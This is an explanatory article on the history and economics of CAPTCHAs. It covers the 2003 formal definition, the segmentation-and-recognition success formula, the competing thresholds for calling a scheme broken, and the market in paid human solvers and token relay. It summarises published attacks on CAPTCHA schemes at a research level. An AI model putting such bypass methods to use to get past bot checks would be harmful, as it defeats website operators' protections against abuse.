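# How long CAPTCHAs lasted, and what counts as breaking one

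## What a CAPTCHA is and how its working life is measured

A CAPTCHA is a test, generated and graded by a computer, that most people pass and current programs should fail. Websites use CAPTCHAs to keep automated scripts out of sign-up forms, polls and ticket sales. For years the usual kind was a picture of distorted letters that the visitor had to retype; other kinds use recordings, photographs or small interactive puzzles. The name is an acronym, more or less, for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. Early papers also call it a "human interaction proof", or HIP. Programs get better at these tasks while people mostly don't, so each design, or scheme, has a limited working life. The length of that life depends a lot on which event one counts as its end.

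### The abuse that came first

AltaVista, a search engine of the 1990s, let anyone submit a web address for indexing, and some users wrote programs that submitted addresses in bulk to push their own pages up the rankings. *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (Baird and Popat, 2002) describes a filter that Andrei Broder and colleagues at the DEC Systems Research Center developed in 1997 to block these programs. It picked letters at random, gave each its own typeface, rotation and size, and sometimes added clutter behind them, so that a person could read the string but text-recognition software could not. Broder told Baird and Popat that the filter had cut spam submissions by over 95 percent. He also told them, in January 2002, that it had been in use for "over a year", which suggests a start later than 1997, so the starting date of this first CAPTCHA is a little uncertain.

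The inventors' patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*, describes an even earlier attempt. In 1996 their company ran an online election poll that displayed an American flag at a random spot on screen, and voters had to click the flag before giving an opinion. For the text test, the inventors thought eight characters and a five-minute limit were enough "at this time", but the right length depended on the computing power available, and they already expected the settings to become outdated.

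Polls supplied the best-known story. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT replied with their own the next day. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000, according to von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, the 2003 paper that gave the field its formal definition. (The US National Science Foundation's retelling, *CAPTCHA and reCAPTCHA*, puts the total at six billion votes. The paper's figures are the ones to trust.)

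Abuse of free email was a bigger commercial worry. Programs were signing up for thousands of accounts a minute, many for sending spam, and others were joining Yahoo's chat rooms to advertise. In September 2000 Yahoo's chief scientist, Udi Manber, took the problem to Carnegie Mellon, where Manuel Blum and his students designed several tests. Yahoo adopted a simpler form of one of them, a distorted-word test called Gimpy.

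### The 2003 definition

Nobody can prove that a program will never pass a test that people can pass. If the brain is a kind of program, one such program already exists. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from cryptography, which is to assume that some problem is hard and then prove that any program that passes the test could also solve it.

The definition first requires that people can pass the test, V. The success of a person or program over V is the probability that V accepts its answer, taken over the random choices of both the test and the test-taker. V is (α, β)-human executable if at least a fraction α of people have success greater than β. For example, at least nine in ten people pass a (0.9, 0.8)-human executable test more than 80 percent of the time. Only experiments can establish whether a test meets this standard, and the results will differ between groups. Colour-blind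 people, for instance, will fail a test that depends on colour.

In the machine half of the definition, an AI problem is a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution over them, and f is the function that gives the right answers. With distorted words, S is the set of pictures, D gives the chance of drawing each one, and f maps each picture to its word. A program that runs in time at most τ and answers correctly with probability at least δ is a (δ, τ) solution. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that finding one is hard.

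The definition of a CAPTCHA uses a reduction, so that any program that beats the test can be used to solve a hard problem. A test V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and there exist a (δ, τ)-hard problem P and a program A such that, given any program B whose success over V exceeds η, A can use B as a component to produce a (δ, τ) solution to P.

In the simplest case, the reduction is trivial. The task in PIX, one of the paper's tests, is to label a distorted picture, so a program that passes PIX can already label distorted pictures. Other reductions yield a program that may succeed less often than the solver, which is any program that answers the test's puzzles unaided. In MATCHA, another test in the paper, the task is only to decide whether one picture is a distorted copy of another. To find the original of a distorted picture, a program must use the MATCHA solver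 to compare it with every picture in the database, and each comparison risks a false match. If the solver passes MATCHA with probability η and the database holds N pictures, the program finds the right original with probability δ ≥ η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)). With 1,000 pictures and a solver that passes 99 percent of the time, this bound guarantees a success rate of only about 5 percent.

A problem counts as "hard" here if the people who work on it agree that it is hard for now. A scheme can therefore stop being a CAPTCHA without changing, because someone has written a better program. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that cryptographers rely on similar agreement when they assume that nobody can factor a 1,024-bit number. They concede that their own assumption is less secure than some, since many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. Blum shared that expectation when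 Robinson interviewed him for *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* (2002). He also told her that the group had decided not to try to define a hard AI problem precisely, though it evidently reversed that decision within a year or so.

CAPTCHAs were still useful as a defence even though the problems they relied on were expected to be solved. A CAPTCHA has to hold only for the few minutes in which someone answers it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades. A program that later solves the problem cannot undo earlier refusals, and the operator can switch to another problem.

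The test's code must also be public, so an attacker may know everything about how the test works except the random choices behind a given puzzle. Without this rule, a designer could rely on a secret, such as a hidden book from which the test takes its paragraphs, and anyone who stole the book would pass without any advance in AI. The Carnegie Mellon group had this problem with an early version of Pix, which used labelled images from a database, so anyone with the database had the answers. They fixed it by distorting each image after selecting it.

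By 2026, researchers largely agreed that CAPTCHA tasks were no longer hard for AI. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) treats the assumption that such tasks are easy for people and hard for AI as already broken, and instead builds a test from tasks that AI agents can finish quickly and people cannot. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), people and AI agents had statistically indistinguishable scores on two kinds of image-grid CAPTCHA (p = 0.77). The agents' clicking patterns still distinguished them from people, but a CAPTCHA in the 2003 sense grades only the answer.

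### The win-win argument

A CAPTCHA lets websites tell people from programs until somebody breaks it, which means solving a useful AI problem. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win and contrasted it with factoring, where a fast method would be useful mainly for breaking codes. They worked out in detail how a program that could undo image distortions would let two people hide messages in ordinary pictures, even if a censor altered every picture on the way.

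Some later breaks fit the argument well. In *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik passed Yahoo's test 92 percent of the time with general object-recognition methods that they had also used to find people in photographs and match handwritten digits. In 2014 Google tested its system for reading house numbers in Street View photographs on its own CAPTCHA service, reCAPTCHA. New Atlas reported that the system read the hardest distorted text with over 99 percent accuracy.

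The weakness of this argument is that the underlying problem can be narrow. A program that passes Yahoo's test can read Yahoo's pictures, but von Ahn and colleagues admit that they had no proof it could read text distorted in any other way. An attacker can use any regularity the designer left in. Chellapilla and Simard, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, noticed that Gimpy's letters were always black, whatever the background, so finding them required no great advance in computer vision. There is also some doubt whether the AI community ever agreed that Yahoo's version was hard, because Malik had told Robinson in advance that he could probably defeat it fairly easily. The argument is sound for a test with a real reduction to a broad problem, but for the tests that websites deployed, one has to examine how each solver worked.

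### Segmentation, recognition and compounding

Reading a distorted string involves two jobs. Segmentation is finding where each character lies, in the right order. Recognition is saying which character each located piece is. If a solver segments a fraction s of puzzles correctly and then recognises each of n characters with accuracy p, its success rate on whole puzzles is

**success rate = s × pⁿ**

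*Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) calculates a solver's success rate as the share of puzzles it segments correctly, multiplied by its recognition rate per character raised to the number of characters. On the seven-character test of the email provider Mailblocks, their solver segmented 88.8 percent of puzzles and recognised 95.9 percent of characters, so it solved 0.888 × 0.959⁷, or 66.2 percent. On Google's test, which averaged 6.5 characters, recognition was not much worse, at 89.3 percent, but the letters often touched and segmentation dropped to 10.2 percent, so the solver's success rate was only 4.89 percent. Perfect segmentation would have raised the Google figure to about 48 percent, while perfect recognition would have raised it only to about 10 percent.

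Chellapilla and Simard explain why segmentation was much the harder job for programs of that time. The program has to try many positions and, at each one, reject everything that isn't a character, a far larger and stranger set than the characters themselves. It also has to choose among the candidates it finds, and if only 8 of 20 are real, there are 125,970 ways to choose 8. Stray arcs that resemble parts of letters create more candidates, and they are easy to add and hardly noticeable to people.

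The exponent matters just as much, because each extra character multiplies the success rate by p again. Designers lengthened their strings for this reason, though longer strings also compound people's errors. The same arithmetic applies to a grid of photographs, where the layout already separates the images, so s is 1. A solver that classifies single photographs with 80 percent accuracy gets all twelve in a grid right about 7 percent of the time. At 90 percent accuracy it solves 28 percent of grids, and at 99 percent it solves 89 percent. Steady progress on single items can therefore make a CAPTCHA seem to fail suddenly when success is measured by whole puzzles.

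The formula is an approximation because it assumes that errors are independent. If the hard characters tend to appear in the same few images, a solver will do better than the product suggests. Chellapilla and colleagues also note that a solver doesn't have to split the work as the formula assumes. If it reads the whole image at once, only its measured success rate counts.

### Five dates for the end of a scheme

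A CAPTCHA scheme's working life can end when a researcher publishes the first attack, when a solver's success rate crosses some threshold, when real attackers get through in large numbers, when someone builds a generic solver (one that handles many schemes without redesign), or when the operator withdraws the scheme. These events can happen years apart, and not always in that order.

The date of the first published attack is the easiest to establish but perhaps the least informative, since it depends on when researchers took an interest. A weak scheme that nobody studied has no such date. The threshold date depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold. Chellapilla and Simard wanted programs to succeed less than once in 10,000 tries. Yahoo's first test drew its words from a list of about 600, so a program that guessed blindly would have succeeded more often than that, and the test failed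 their standard before anyone attacked it.

Operators care about abuse, which outsiders can rarely see. In 2010 a researcher named Houck published an attack on reCAPTCHA. Google changed the test, and Houck adapted his program and reported beating the new version 30 percent of the time. But Google told Dark Reading, for *Researcher Cracks ReCAPTCHA*, that it had seen no sign of anyone using the attack in earnest. At Yahoo, account abuse kept rising after the company introduced its test, and Manber told Robinson that he couldn't say whether the abusers were solving the puzzles or getting round them. Some seemed to be paying people to type the answers, a form of abuse that can defeat a test no program has solved.

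A generic solver matters because the operator can't stop it with a small change to the puzzle. Malik thought in 2002 that writing a program for one particular test was feasible but a waste of time, since a simple change to the puzzle would defeat it. Schneier's *New Attacks on CAPTCHAs* reproduces an abstract describing an attack that was harder to stop this way. With a minor change, the attack also worked on a newer version of reCAPTCHA, which used a defence the attack's designers had not known about.

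A CAPTCHA can stay in use for years after it is broken. Google announced in 2014 that AI could read reCAPTCHA's hardest distorted text with 99.8 percent accuracy, and its support staff later gave this as the reason for retiring version 1, in *Google dismiss recaptcha v1*, a forum thread opened by the user Backit in January 2018. But Google's *Changelog* dates the formal deprecation to May 2016 and the shutdown to 1 April 2018, about four years after the announcement. Google may have waited partly because it no longer relied mainly on the letters to identify humans. Google (2013) had already written that they served "less as a test of humanity" than as an occasion to watch how the visitor behaved. A test can also be withdrawn before an attack on it is presented. In 2012, Google altered reCAPTCHA's audio test hours before a group of hackers was due to present an attack with 99 percent accuracy,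 as Gizmodo reported in *How Hackers Nearly Took Down Google's reCaptcha System*.

That episode points to a difficulty with any service that one company runs centrally for many websites. The company can change the puzzles for everyone overnight and keep the same name. Google's audio test used spoken digits in 2017, when a University of Maryland team solved it 85 percent of the time. Google switched to spoken phrases in 2018, and the team's revised program then solved 90 percent, according to TechTarget's *UnCAPTCHA attack updated to bypass spoken phrases*. These are two separate schemes, each with its own dates. In 2013 Google also began serving different classes of puzzle to users depending on how risky they looked, so two researchers who tested "reCAPTCHA" in the same week could have been measuring different tests.

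## The success rate at which a CAPTCHA counts as broken

Researchers have called CAPTCHAs broken at success rates from 0.01 to 50 percent. A solver that reads one puzzle in twenty has therefore broken a scheme by some standards but not by others. Most of the disagreement is about how much an attacker loses from a failed try and gains from a successful one.

### Where the thresholds come from

The strictest figure in common use is Chellapilla and Simard's limit of 1 success in 10,000 attempts, or 0.01 percent. When Chellapilla and colleagues restated it in 2005, they said it depended on the cost of the attack and the value of the service, but later papers tend to quote the number without that condition. Chellapilla's group also wanted people to succeed nearly 90 percent of the time. They warned that a test which people pass 90 percent of the time and programs pass 1 percent of the time may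 not be good enough if failed attempts cost the attacker almost nothing.

They started with the price of hiring people to type the answers, which limits how much a CAPTCHA can cost a spammer. By their estimate, a puzzle at sign-up added at most about 0.002 cents to the cost of each message sent from the new email account. The lowest estimate of what a spam message cost or earned was about 0.0025 cents, and many spammers made five to ten times that. So a spammer could pay people to solve every puzzle and still make a small profit. The figure of 1 in 10,000 doesn't follow from these prices alone. Presumably they also compared software with hired people: if an automatic try costs a ten-thousandth of what a person charges per answer, a program that succeeds once in 10,000 tries costs the same per solved puzzle as the person.

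Six years later, Bursztein, Beauxis and colleagues at Stanford raised the limit a hundredfold, to 1 percent, in *The Failure of Noise-Based Non-Continuous Audio Captchas*. They reasoned that an attacker with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that can number in the millions, could easily make 100 attempts for every fraudulent account. They admitted that there was "room for some debate". Later the same year, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) kept the 1 percent figure in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* and called the 2005 goal "too ambitious", because random guesses can succeed.

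The guessing argument holds only for schemes with few possible answers. Someone who flips a coin for each of twelve cat-or-dog photographs gets all twelve right once in 4,096 tries, which exceeds the 0.01 percent limit. But six random letters allow over 300 million answers, so guessing is no reason to relax the limit there. The botnet argument is better, although nobody measured its round figure of 100 tries per account.

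*CAPTCHAs*, a survey of mainly German websites by Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues, gives a threshold of 5 percent. It attributes the figure to the developers of reCAPTCHA as a "rule of thumb" and offers no derivation. It adds that the threshold depends heavily on the application, and that the figure applies only to programs, not to attackers who pass the puzzles to cheap human labour.

Hossen and Hei (2021), in *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System*, mention another relaxation of the 2005 limit, to 0.6 percent, which they credit to the designers of Asirra, Microsoft's cats-and-dogs test. This figure is second-hand and should be treated with caution. The abstract of *Asirra*, by Elson, Douceur and colleagues, gives a computer a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving the test, but that is a forecast of how programs would perform, not a limit on what a website should tolerate. For their own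 attack, Hossen and Hei aimed for a success rate above 50 percent. They imagined an attacker with one small computer and one network address, who could not risk failing often.

The 40 percent threshold is the most recent and the least well supported. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven AI models on 18 types of visual puzzle and set 40 percent success on a single try as "a working CAPTCHA threshold". They counted a type as broken if the models' average success rate was above 40 percent with both plain and optimised instructions. But an attacker would use the best model, so the average makes a puzzle look safer than it is.

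### What retries do to a success rate

If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average for one success. The chance of at least one success within k tries is

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

| Threshold | Source | Average tries per success | Success within 3 tries | Success within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Chellapilla and colleagues | 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
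| 0.6% | credited to Elson and colleagues | 167 | 1.8% | 45% |
| 1% | Bursztein and colleagues | 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 5% | credited to reCAPTCHA's developers | 20 | 14% | 99.4% |
| 40% | Wang and colleagues | 2.5 | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | Hossen and Hei | 2 | 87.5% | over 99.9% |

The best argument for the 40 percent line is in the "within 3 tries" column. Wang and colleagues use the same formula and point out that above 40 percent, success within three tries soon passes 80 percent. If a website shuts visitors out after three tries, a solver becomes dependable at a success rate of roughly 40 percent, but a 5 percent solver is just as dependable for an attacker with 100 tries.

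The formula holds only if the tries are independent and equally hard. Wang and colleagues assume that each retry brings a new puzzle of the same type, which is reasonable for many services but wrong for a site that follows Baecher and colleagues' advice to make the puzzles harder after several failures.

Whether a scheme counts as broken depends heavily on the threshold. The slides for the Stanford talk, *Text-based captchas strengths and weakness* (2011), list one program's success rates on the text schemes of 15 popular websites, from 93 percent on Megaupload down to zero on Google and reCAPTCHA. At a threshold of 1 percent, 13 of the 15 are broken. Requiring more than 5 percent leaves 11, because it excludes Skyrock at 2 percent and Baidu at exactly 5. Only seven are broken at 40 percent and five at 50. In the 2005 attacks, Chellapilla and colleagues solved 4.9 percent of Ticketmaster's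 puzzles and almost the same share of Google's, so both schemes narrowly survived under the rule credited to reCAPTCHA's developers.

Low thresholds are also hard to test. Bursztein and colleagues wanted test sets of at least 1,000 puzzles that the solver had not seen in training, so that reaching 1 percent would take at least ten correct answers and one easy puzzle couldn't decide the result. Even ten correct answers out of 1,000 are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Requiring ten correct answers at a threshold of 0.01 percent would take 100,000 labelled puzzles. If a solver fails all 1,000 puzzles in a test, the result establishes with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is below about 0.3 percent. This is enough to show that the scheme held at the 1 percent standard, but not to determine whether it met the 2005 standard of 0.01 percent.

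### When failure is cheap

*Character Segmentation for Automatic CAPTCHA Solving* (Makris and Town, 2014) defines a CAPTCHA as secure if automated attacks cost more in the long run than the attacker can expect to gain. Suppose each try costs c, each success is worth v, and the success rate is p. Leaving out the cost of writing the solver, which an attacker can spread over all the successes, an attack is profitable when p × v is greater than c, so the break-even success rate is c/v. A threshold of 0.01 percent therefore fits a CAPTCHA where a success is worth 10,000 times the cost of a try, and a threshold of 5 percent fits one where it is worth 20 times that cost.

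The break-even success rate is lower when retries cost little and higher when the target is worth little. A botnet owner pays almost nothing for another attempt, and a fast solver lowers the cost further. Baecher and colleagues contrast a program that posts advertisements on a blog with one that tries to break into an email account. A blog's operator can tolerate a solver that an email provider can't, even if both use the same puzzles, so strictly speaking a scheme is broken only for a given use. Makris and Town suspected that the economics had changed since the early papers and wanted a newer metric. They didn't have one, so they used 1 percent, which they called the more conservative choice because it makes a break harder to claim.

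Lockouts and rate limits also raise the break-even rate, because each failure then uses up part of a limited allowance. Websites usually limit attempts by network address. Asirra's designers proposed their own limiter, called a "token bucket", and in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, Golle later examined how it affected an attack. Such limits do little unless operators enforce them. Hossen and Hei sent hCaptcha 200 requests from a single address, 30 seconds apart, and their program still passed over 90 percent of the time. Limits by address can also block legitimate users, since everyone in a university or company may share one address.

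Limiting the number of tries blocks few honest visitors. Someone who passes 81 percent of the time on one try will pass 99.3 percent of the time within three, while a program that solves 1 percent of CAPTCHAs will pass only about 3 percent of the time. But the limit applies to each address, and a botnet has many. With three tries from each of a million machines, the same program would open about 30,000 accounts. The 2011 threshold makes sense against a botnet, and the 50 percent benchmark against someone with a laptop.

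If a website penalises wrong answers, a careful attacker will skip the puzzles that the solver is unsure of. Bursztein and colleagues therefore measure both coverage, the share of puzzles a solver attempts, and precision, the share of those attempts it gets right. A solver that attempts 2 percent of puzzles and gets half of them right has a precision of 50 percent but solves only 1 percent of all puzzles. It is dangerous to a website that penalises only wrong answers, but weak against one that limits how many puzzles a visitor may request. Baecher and colleagues note that dictionary words make skipping easier, because a program can check its reading against a word list and discard hopeless answers before submitting them.

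### Asking more than once

In the 2003 paper that defined CAPTCHAs, von Ahn and colleagues are more tolerant of imperfect tests. They argue that any positive gap between the pass rates of people and programs is enough, because the website can widen it by repeating the test, which they call gap amplification. In their example, a program that passes 10 percent of the time passes twice in a row only 1 percent of the time. If people pass 90 percent of the time, they pass twice in a row 81 percent of the time.

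Demanding a perfect run soon becomes expensive for people. Four in a row would bring the program down to 0.01 percent, the 2005 limit, but only 66 percent of people would get through. The general method is kinder. The website gives m tests, with fresh puzzles each time, and accepts anyone who passes more than k of them. If people pass a single test with probability β and programs with probability η, the designer looks for the smallest m for which some k satisfies

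**people: Σ C(m, i) βⁱ (1 − β)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≥ 1 − ε**

**programs: Σ C(m, i) ηⁱ (1 − η)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≤ ε**

Both sums run from i = k + 1 to m, C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of m, and ε is the error the designer will accept. In the printed paper, the second sum runs from 0 to k, which would limit the program's chance of failing and must be a mistake. With the same success rates of 90 percent for people and 10 percent for programs, a website that gives five puzzles and asks for three correct answers will admit 99.1 percent of people and 0.9 percent of programs. To meet both of the 2005 targets, it would have to give eight puzzles and ask for six correct answers.

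The number of puzzles a website needs to tell people from programs grows roughly as ln(1/ε)/(β − η)², where β is the success rate of people, η is that of programs, and ε is the acceptable chance of error. If the gap between the two success rates halves, the website needs about four times as many puzzles, and if the gap closes, no number is enough. For example, if programs improve from 10 percent to 80 while people stay at 90, the gap shrinks from 80 points to 10 and the website needs about 64 times as many.

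This is the basis for counting a scheme as broken only when programs do as well as people, rather than when they reach a fixed success rate. Chellapilla and colleagues reject that idea, saying that a test at which people are merely somewhat better is not sufficient. Von Ahn and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but they concede that people have to sit through the tests and that m, the number of repetitions, should be as small as possible. How much repetition visitors will tolerate is a practical question, and answering it requires knowing how well people do on the tests.

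### How well people do

The first large measurement came in 2010, when Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues collected puzzles from 13 image schemes and 8 audio schemes for *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* They paid people to answer them, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Three people answered each puzzle, for a total of over 318,000 answers. All three agreed on 71 percent of the image puzzles on average, but on only 31 percent of the audio ones. If errors are independent and wrong answers rarely coincide, this implies about 89 percent accuracy per person for images and 68 percent for audio. Among the image schemes, three-way agreement ranged from 93 percent at the payment company Authorize.net to 35 percent at the Russian email provider Mail.ru.

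The study used agreement between workers to estimate accuracy because its puzzles were scraped from websites, without the right answers. eBay's own records for one week in 2009 provided a check. They covered nearly 14 million puzzles and implied a success rate of 98.5 percent, against 93 percent for eBay's image puzzles in the study. Paid workers answering 39 puzzles in a row may simply have been less careful than customers trying to use the site. The audio figures probably make those puzzles look easier than they were, since about half the workers gave up on the audio task.

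eBay's scheme is a good case for comparing the two views, because the Stanford solver passed it 43 percent of the time in 2011. By the 1 percent standard it was thoroughly broken. On the gap view it still had 50 points in hand, even using the study's lower figure for people. But to admit at least 90 percent of people and at most 1 percent of programs, eBay would have had to give each visitor twelve puzzles and ask for ten correct answers. Few shoppers would have stayed for that, so the gap was of little use to eBay even though it was large.

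By 2023 it was in doubt whether people still solved CAPTCHAs better than programs did. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles, most of them served live by the companies that run them, and compared the results with the best figures for automated solvers they could find in earlier papers.

| Type | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
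|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |

Searles and colleagues conclude that programs can beat people on speed and accuracy across these types, but the table supports a slightly weaker claim. On reCAPTCHA's images, the program's 17.5 seconds falls inside the human range. The human accuracy of 71 to 85 percent for the checkbox matches the share of participants whom Google let through without an image puzzle, so it seems to measure Google's suspicion more than their skill. For distorted text, accuracy again means agreement between participants, and it rises from 65 to 85 percent overall if one ignores capitalization. The participants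 were also reading puzzles from three Chinese websites, while the program's 99.8 percent appears to be Google's 2014 result on reCAPTCHA. The hCaptcha row is the most persuasive, though its program score also comes from a separate study.

The setting also affects the human figures. In the main study of 1,000 people, the half who believed they were testing account-creation forms took 26.7 percent longer on average than the half who knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. Pass rates also exclude people who leave before finishing, as 174 of 574 did in a follow-up study. Some newer work counts retries as well. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of seven deployed audio schemes, measured how often 63 people succeeded over several attempts.

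Requiring several puzzles in a row doesn't help a scheme like hCaptcha's, which programs pass more often than people do. If people pass 81 percent of the time and programs pass 98 percent, requiring two puzzles admits 66 percent of the people and 96 percent of the programs. Each further puzzle would turn away more of the visitors the website wants.

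## Paid human solvers and the economic meaning of broken

An attacker who has no program that can pass a CAPTCHA can pay someone to type the answer. Solving services sell answers in bulk for any CAPTCHA that people can solve, and in 2010 they charged as little as $1 per 1,000.

### How an answer gets back in time

*Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes how a CAPTCHA is typically solved for pay. GYC Automator, a program that creates Gmail accounts in bulk, encounters Google's CAPTCHA and sends the picture to DeCaptcher, a service that charges $2 per 1,000 answers. DeCaptcher passes it to PixProfit, a website where workers type answers for $1 per 1,000. A worker types the letters, and the answer goes back through both services to the program, which enters it in Gmail's form. The median wait across the services in the study was 14 seconds.

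A time limit short enough to stop hired workers would lock out customers too. Stefan Savage, who co-wrote the study, explained why in the comments under an article on the market by Krebs on Security (2012), a security news site. Suppose honest visitors take 15 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A limit of 30 seconds lets nearly all of them through. Sending the puzzle from the US West Coast to China and back adds about 0.2 seconds, far less than the variation in honest visitors' times.

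Newer services such as reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha run inside the visitor's browser and, if the visitor passes, issue a token, a string of characters that the website checks with the CAPTCHA company. Solving services therefore need more than a copy of the picture. Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues found in *C-FRAME* that the worker's software now requests the puzzle directly from the CAPTCHA company, as if the worker were visiting the target site, and the customer receives the resulting token. Google's tokens expire after two minutes. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) attributes the weakness to tokens not being tied to the machine on which the puzzle was solved. Researchers had proposed moving, game-like puzzles as a defence because they are hard to relay frame by frame, but the new method undermines that defence because the puzzle no longer has to be relayed.

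For *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, researchers joined one large service, 2Captcha, as workers and intercepted its instructions. Their sample task allowed 120 seconds and listed a rate of 0.001, presumably in dollars, which would be $1 per 1,000 answers.

### The market in 2010

Between September 2009 and February 2010, Motoyama's group bought answers from eight services. They collected about 7,500 puzzles from each of 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA. Every five minutes, they sent one puzzle to all the services at once. Two of the eight went out of business during the study, probably because their rivals charged less.

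| Service | Price per 1,000 | Median error rate | Median response time | Answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigate | $1.00 | 12.4% | 9.6 s | 27–41 |
| CaptchaBot | $1.00 | 13.3% | 12.8 s | 14–15 |
| DeCaptcher | $2.00 | 10.3% | 17.1 s | 14–15 |
| CaptchaBypass | $5.00 | 13.4% | 15.9 s | not measured |
| BeatCaptchas | $6.00 | 10.3% | 17.3 s | 8 |
| BypassCaptcha | $6.50 | 19.9% | 14.1 s | 4 |
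| CaptchaGateway | $6.60 | 11.9% | 21.3 s | not measured |
| ImageToText | $20.00 | 11.3% | 9.4 s | not measured |

The error rates are rough because the group had no answer key. It counted the services' most common answer as the right one, and a manual check found that this failed for about 8 percent of puzzles. Error rates varied much more between schemes than between services. The median was 5 percent on PayPal's puzzles, 28 percent on reCAPTCHA's and 57 percent on those of Youku, a Chinese video site. Youku's rate may be high because the workers had not seen many of its puzzles.

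Paying more bought little extra accuracy on ordinary puzzles. Some of the more expensive services had deals with makers of spamming software, who steered customers to them. ImageToText was the most expensive, but its workers were adaptable. When the group sent out an unfamiliar puzzle that asked workers to find all the cats in a set of photographs, ImageToText solved 40 percent and the next best service 20 percent. Its workers even solved two number puzzles in Klingon, which the group had included as a control.

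Antigate never reached its limit under the heaviest load the researchers could afford. They estimated from its speed that at least 400 to 500 people were working on their orders. They put the whole industry's capacity at around a million puzzles a day, which looks cautious because Antigate alone would solve 2.3 million a day at 27 answers a second.

To see the workers' side, the group signed up with PixProfit and with Kolotibablo, which supplied Antigate. They didn't want to solve puzzles for attackers themselves, so they sent each puzzle back to the same service as paying customers, and its regular workers answered it. Over 82 days they saw about 54,000 puzzles, and Microsoft's were the most common on both sites.

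Kolotibablo paid from $0.50 to a little over $0.75 per 1,000 answers. Average monthly pay for its 100 best-paid workers fell from $106 at the start of December 2009 to $47 a month later, after the site cut its bonuses. Advertised wages had been as high as $10 per 1,000 in 2007, before recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The researchers checked where the workers were by sending them pictures that said "Enter the current time" in 14 languages. Most people retyped the words, but 1,583 replies gave a recognisable time, and 78 percent of those matched the time zone that covers China.

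### Why software lost to people

The same study tested two pieces of solving software, including Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on forums. When version 5.0 came out in October 2008, it could pass the default CAPTCHAs of four major forum packages. On a cheap netbook, all but one of its built-in solvers were right every time, usually within a second. The other was right 35 percent of the time on a noisier scheme. The forum developers changed their puzzles, and by 2010 only one major package, Simple Machines Forum, still had a default test that Xrumer could pass. By then Xrumer's developer had connected it to Antigate and CaptchaBot, so that hired people could solve the puzzles the software couldn't.

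The second program, reCaptchaOCR, was a proof of concept by Jonathan Wilkins aimed only at reCAPTCHA. On samples of 100 puzzles, it solved 30 percent of those from early 2008 and 18 percent of those from late 2009. reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles again by late January 2010, and the program had not been updated to handle them when the study appeared.

Motoyama and colleagues think this pattern favours the defender. With spam or viruses, the attacker usually produces something new and the defender has to recognise it. With CAPTCHAs the roles are reversed, since a website can switch puzzles cheaply and the attacker must learn to read the new ones. Sites can also detect a widely used solver because it changes the overall success rate, and some well-run sites kept a replacement puzzle ready. The group calculated that a solver that cost $10,000 to build and was 30 percent accurate would need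 more than 65 million tries to become cheaper than people paid $0.50 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs solved. The owner of one solving service, whom they call Mr. E, had tried automation and told them it was "a big waste of time."

### The price of an answer

The group concluded that a CAPTCHA is best understood as a cost imposed on attackers. It works if an answer costs more than the access is worth. In their example, a spam message earns about $0.00001, so at $1 per 1,000 answers, a spammer must send about 100 messages from a new email account to recover the cost of its CAPTCHA. If the provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money, even if hired workers solve every puzzle. The earnings figure is inferred from one earlier study of a different kind of spam, and the group advises taking it "with a grain of salt".

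The price of human labour also sets the standard that software has to meet. It takes the place of v, the value of a success, in the earlier break-even sum. If people charge w for a correct answer, software that costs c per try and succeeds with probability p is cheaper only if

**c < p × w**

At $1 per 1,000, w is 0.1 cents, so software with a 1 percent success rate must cost less than 0.001 cents per try. At a success rate of 0.01 percent, the limit Chellapilla and Simard proposed, it must cost less than 0.00001 cents per try.

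In its faster setting, reCaptchaOCR took 12 seconds per puzzle on a laptop and solved 17 percent of the late-2009 puzzles. To compete with people charging $1 per 1,000 puzzles, it had to cost less than 0.017 cents per try, or about 5 cents per hour of computer time. Someone with a botnet could manage that, but anyone paying more for computer time would have done better to hire people. This comparison leaves out the penalty for wrong answers, since many forums blocked an address after five to seven of them.

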